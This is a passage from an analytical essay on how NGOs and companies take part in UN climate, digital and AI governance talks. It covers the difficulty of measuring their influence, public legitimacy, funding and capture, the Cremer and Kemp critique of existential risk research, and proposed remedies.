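The data showed that states with weaker civil services and more at stake were less likely to have a civil society member, the opposite of what would be expected if governments invited outsiders for their information. The estimated probability was 16% for states with the weakest bureaucracies and 37% for those with the strongest. It rose from about 10% for the poorest states to 59% for the richest. For members of the Alliance of Small Island States, whose land is at risk from rising seas, it was 9%, against 27% for other states. There are exceptions, such as the Pacific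 state of Vanuatu, which has tended to appoint NGO specialists in environmental law.

By 2011, 70% of delegations included civil society representatives, according to Gampfer, a researcher at ETH Zurich. *Civil society participation in global governance*, by Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer, attributes such invitations partly to "contagion" from one government to another. At least for delegations, this weakens the theory that governments give NGOs access in exchange for information. A rich government with a good climate ministry may invite an NGO because other governments do, or to please people at home.

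### Mistaking agreement for influence

Governments choose whom to invite, and they have reason to prefer people who share their views. NGOs also choose whom to approach. Klöck contrasts two possible strategies, approaching the most powerful delegations or the most responsive ones. A group that approaches only sympathetic governments will look successful whatever it does.

An invented example shows how this can mislead researchers. Suppose ten governments are negotiating cuts in emissions. Five already plan to cut by 40% and include an environmental NGO in their delegations. The other five plan to cut by 10% and include none. During the talks, all ten add two percentage points in response to news of severe floods. A researcher who compared only the results would find average cuts of 42% with an NGO and 12% without, and might attribute the 30-point difference to the NGOs. In fact the NGOs had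 no effect, because the governments' earlier plans account for the whole difference and the floods account for the two added points.

Böhmelt (2013), in *Civil society lobbying and countries' climate change policies*, tried to correct for this by matching, which compares states that are as similar as possible except that one had lobbyists on its delegation. Only business groups appeared to have a causal effect, and contrary to expectations they moved states towards greener policies. Environmental NGOs had no detectable effect.

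Research on an earlier period had different results. Böhmelt and Betzold (2013), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, studied environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998 and found stronger commitments where environmental NGOs had more access and where more of them took part. But the two factors did not combine as the theory predicted. The matching study deals better with the problem in the invented example, though matching can only allow for measured differences, which do not include a minister's private enthusiasm for an agreement.

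Democracy complicates the comparison further. Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi (2015), in *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems*, point out that democratic institutions give NGOs more room to work and also independently lead to better environmental policies, so NGOs may add less than they appear to. The same difficulty applies to *Does climate advocacy matter?* (2022), which used data on more than 4,000 organisations between 1997 and 2016 and found that countries passed more climate laws as groups in favour of them mobilised. Opposing groups weakened this effect but could hardly block new laws.

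Influence is also hard to measure by comparing submissions with the final text. CENTR, an association of European internet registries, wrote in *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) that the adopted Compact "to some extent reflects" its submission. But Komaitis (2024), in *The Global Digital Compact*, catalogued the views in 178 submissions from the internet community. If dozens of groups and several governments ask for the same thing, the final text cannot show whose request influenced the drafters, or whether they already had the idea.

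Global Partners Digital's *Stakeholder Positions on WSIS20 Elements Paper Comparative Analysis* (2025) compared submissions from governments and others at an early stage of a UN review of digital policy. It was meant to guide lobbying, but a researcher could use such a record of what participants wanted before drafting began to see which governments later moved, and towards whom. This would still miss some influence, because an NGO that persuades a ministry to drop a bad proposal leaves no trace in the text.

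### Recent studies of technology talks

Research on AI talks has so far mostly described procedures and participants. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that at UNESCO and in the General Assembly, states consulted widely, then negotiated the commitments separately among themselves. They disagreed about how to keep the leading role for governments. The Pact was negotiated in a similar way, so closed negotiation was not limited to one summit.

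Separate streams also make it hard for participants to see how their work was used. In CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, a participant in the consultations says it was unclear how the final text reflected the submissions. The participant welcomed the text's language on encryption and privacy but could not tell whether it was there because of outside groups.

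*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of national consultations on AI in three countries, argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. It also shows how much the mix of respondents depends on the way a government runs its consultation. In Australia, 161 individuals, 106 firms, 66 universities and research groups, and 65 non-profit organisations responded. The mix was very different in the other two countries, where governments had publicised and designed their consultations differently. The differing priorities in the UN's AI consultation may likewise partly reflect how the UN sought responses.

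### Does participation make a decision more legitimate?

Participation might have value even when it doesn't change the text, if it makes people more willing to accept the result. Gampfer summarises three experiments on this question, conducted with Thomas Bernauer on an international sample of online participants.

In the first, participants put together a five-member delegation to a climate conference, and most chose two or three people from government and the rest from civil society. In the second, some participants saw an all-government delegation, while others saw one that included an environmental NGO, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and effectiveness. In the third, ratings fell sharply when participants were told that civil society would lose its places from the following year, and rose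 substantially when they were told it would gain them.

The second experiment is closer to real life, since most people only see one arrangement. In the third, participants are told about a change and then asked for their opinion again, which encourages them to react. Still, it suggests that removing NGOs does more damage than never having admitted them, if the public finds out. NGOs are well placed to tell people. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries, in which messages from governments and civil society affected opinions of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did.

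### Where the groups come from and who pays

About 60% of the NGOs in the survey by Tallberg and colleagues had their headquarters in highly developed countries, which at the time had under a fifth of the world's population. The true imbalance may be larger, because about half of the groups that declined the telephone survey cited a lack of resources. At the UN, 70% of participants had no more than 30 permanent staff, and 16% were profit-oriented groups, such as business associations.

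The governments involved in AI policy are an even narrower group. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), citing UN figures, reports that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives and only seven took part in all of them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that countries such as Britain and the United States dominate the discussion. An African NGO that gets into one of these meetings may have no delegation from its own government to lobby.

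There seem to be no overall figures on who funds NGOs at the UN, but funding for existential risk research is better documented. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists the main donors, nearly all of them from the technology industry. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy, set up by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given more than $330 million by December 2021 for work on global catastrophes, biosecurity and AI risks, though not all of it concerned existential risk. A few people have had a lot of influence over which dangers get studied, though this doesn't make the research wrong.

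### Speaking for the public and the unborn

NGOs are unelected, and critics can ask why a foundation-funded office in Geneva should have a say that ordinary citizens do not. Gampfer also mentions concerns that NGOs may promote narrow special interests and that too many voices could make agreement harder.

The usual reply is that NGOs decide nothing and only offer facts and arguments, which governments are free to reject. This reply is strong when an NGO makes a claim that anyone can check, such as that a draft leaves out police use of autonomous weapons. It is weaker when an NGO says what "the people" want, because the NGO's authority then depends on whom it has asked. *Filling the gap?* (Dombrowski, 2010) describes how environmental and development NGOs tried to bring the voices of affected people into the climate talks. Many governments at the UN were not freely elected either, which weakens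 their claim to represent their people but gives NGOs no mandate.

Future people are harder to represent because nobody can ask them what they want. Governments, whose voters are all alive today, face this problem as much as NGOs do, and the proposed UN envoy would have faced it too. Supporters of such advocacy can argue that otherwise nobody would speak for future people, and that some interests, such as breathable air, are safe to assume. But two groups could both claim to speak for future people while one demands more nuclear power and the other its abolition, and future people cannot dismiss an advocate who misjudges their interests. It is safer to treat these groups as advocates who must prove their case than as representatives.

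### Company access and capture

The UN counts companies as stakeholders, and some of its critics see this as an opening for regulatory capture. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines capture as an industry or other special interest gaining undue influence over its regulators. It treats large AI firms' influence on policy as a form of capture and argues for giving workers an equal voice with AI makers.

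A company can influence officials without attending meetings, by shaping the evidence they rely on. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology firms restrict access to the data that regulators need, and that lenient rules on disclosing funding let them steer academic research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. This shows a conflict of interest, though not that it changed the article's advice.

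The main argument for including companies is that governments cannot regulate a technology they do not understand. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes industry leaders as essential to AI summits, along with technical experts and civil society. Böhmelt's matching study also suggests that business lobbying does not always weaken policy. But that study covers climate talks, where some firms profit from stricter rules, and its result may not apply to AI developers. Excluding companies from UN meetings would also do little about their less visible lobbying in national capitals.

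Capture is most likely where the regulated company is the only source of information. Disclosure of funding and independent access to data would help more than equal seats and speaking time, which would still leave unions and NGOs without the company's data.

### Democratising existential risk studies

The best-known argument about representation in this field came from two researchers inside it, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. When they first published their critique, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. In a revised version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that what they call the "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field.

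In their account, this approach assumes that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, especially in the lives of enhanced "posthuman" beings. Failing to reach that future then counts as an existential catastrophe, and preventing that becomes an overwhelming moral duty. One odd result is that if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Nick Bostrom's definition, just like extinction in a nuclear war.

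Cremer and Kemp think few people share this outlook. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, and the approach relies on total utilitarianism, a narrower form of it. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that such figures don't show the view to be false, but they argue that it is risky to rely on a single minority view when deciding which dangers humanity should accept, because nobody knows which moral theory is right. The field could even recommend responses that do more harm than good.

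They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what its future should contain. They also want a wider range of methods and people, and public deliberation on policy proposals. Some of this has happened; for example, Sundaram and Mani's 2025 definition of existential risk leaves out the loss of humanity's potential.

One answer to the critique is that academics explore ideas and do not make decisions. Cremer and Kemp reply that these academics seek influence and have it, citing the mention of existential risk in Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*. Toby Ord did advise on the report, but Guterres used the term loosely and his examples have little to do with a posthuman future, so the report is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems.

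Another answer is that many moral traditions give reasons to prevent extinction, including duties to descendants. Cremer and Kemp agree, but say that these traditions don't support putting the far future ahead of people alive now. This seems right, but it also limits their criticism, because a government can adopt most of the field's practical proposals, such as better controls on dangerous pathogens, without accepting any of its philosophy.

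A harder objection is that a democratic process includes only living people, who may prefer to leave the burdens to their descendants. Public deliberation could therefore make the field more representative of today's population but less protective of future people. The few surveys that Cremer and Kemp cite do not settle this, because people's answers about future lives vary with context and question wording.

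### Four remedies and the evidence for them

Campaigners and researchers have proposed several ways to make participation fairer. No one has run anything like a controlled test of them at the UN, so the evidence in the table is indirect.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and visa support | Admitted groups cannot afford to come or cannot enter the country | Donors paid for some participants at the 2026 AI Dialogue, with no measured effect on results | Money does not produce a visa |
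| Published criteria for objections | States exclude groups without giving reasons | Estonia's published reasons in the cyber talks let others judge them | A state can meet the criteria on paper and still object |
| A civil society envoy | No senior UN official has the job of improving access | None directly | States have already refused to fund an envoy for future generations |
| A citizens' assembly | NGOs are unelected and mostly from richer countries | National assemblies, such as Norway's in 2025 | Governments can ignore it |

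In the influence survey, groups with more staff did not report more influence at the UN. But the survey covered only groups already involved with an international organisation, so its results cannot be used to judge what travel support would do for groups that never attend.

Publishing criteria would cost almost nothing, but the cyber talks suggest that the criteria would need an appeal or a vote to back them up. An envoy could press for such changes but could not impose them.

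A citizens' assembly is the only one of the four that deals with the complaint about unelected groups. Cremer and Kemp use "elite" to mean a group unlikely to result from random selection, so members chosen by lot would not be an elite in that sense. The assembly still could not include the unborn, and its members would depend on experts to brief them, which would give considerable influence to whoever chose the experts.

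The Global Digital Rights Coalition (GDRC, 2025) made a more modest and better-supported proposal in its comments on the same UN digital review. It asked states to let stakeholders observe all preparatory meetings, publish transcripts after each session and hold only the final stage in private. Tallberg and colleagues found that access was the most consistent predictor of reported influence in all five organisations they surveyed. Transcripts would also help groups that cannot travel, which matters more now because the coalition reports that it has become harder for civil society to enter the United States. They would also show which state asked for a change, information that studies of influence usually lack. However, diplomats would probably do more of their bargaining in private before the recorded session begins.
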